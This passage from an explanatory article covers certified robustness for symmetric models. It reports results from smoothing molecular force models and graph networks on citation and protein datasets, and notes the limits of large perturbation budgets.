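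The certified changes are tiny. A carbon-hydrogen bond is about 110,000 femtometres long, so 2 femtometres is roughly one part in 55,000. The stated purpose is robustness to errors in measurements or earlier simulation steps, not to an attacker. Schuchardt and colleagues also tested noise of 10 and 100 femtometres, and both the certified distance and the bound on the forces grew about linearly with the noise. If the growth were exactly linear, noise of 100 femtometres would raise the DimeNet++ bounds to between 8 and 50 times the test error.

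### Labels on graphs

For a graph, the group consists of all renumberings of the nodes, and the aligned distance is the graph edit distance, the smallest number of edges one has to add or delete to turn one graph into a renumbered copy of the other. Existing certificates for graph networks are stated in terms of changed entries in a fixed numbering, but by the argument above they already hold for the edit distance.

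Schuchardt and colleagues smoothed a two-layer graph network on Cora-ML, a network of scientific papers linked by citations, by deleting each edge with probability 0.8 and adding each missing edge with probability 0.001. The noise treats all nodes alike, so it preserves the symmetry. It is also so heavy that more than three-quarters of the edges in a noisy copy are random, because only 0.14% of the possible edges exist in Cora-ML.

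Additions and deletions can also have different costs. Raising the cost of additions increased certified accuracy substantially for the same budget, while raising the cost of deletions had almost no effect. Deterministic certificates showed the same pattern for changes to node attributes on Citeseer, another citation network. With a budget of 25, certified accuracy was 6.6% when every change cost 1 and 23.4% when additions cost 4. Some increase is inevitable, because the attacker can make only 6 additions instead of 25, but the lack of a similar effect for deletions suggests that additions are what limits the guarantee. On PROTEINS, where the task is to classify whole graphs, the order reversed, with certified accuracy of 61.2% when deletions cost more and 55.6% when additions did.

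The symmetry argument cannot strengthen a weak starting certificate. On Cora-ML, a method that tracks an interval for every value in the network certified at most 10 attribute changes, while a tighter method certified more than 50.

A large budget is not always desirable either. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) examines synthetic graphs whose generating rule determines the correct label of every node, so one can check whether an attack has changed it. In one setting, the attacker may change two more edges than the target node has. If the node has three neighbours, the attacker can cut all three links and add two new ones. For 99.4% of the target nodes, at least one permitted graph changed the correct label. A certificate over the whole budget would guarantee the same prediction on all permitted graphs, so for nearly all of these nodes the prediction would be wrong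 on at least one graph, even though it doesn't depend on how the nodes are numbered.
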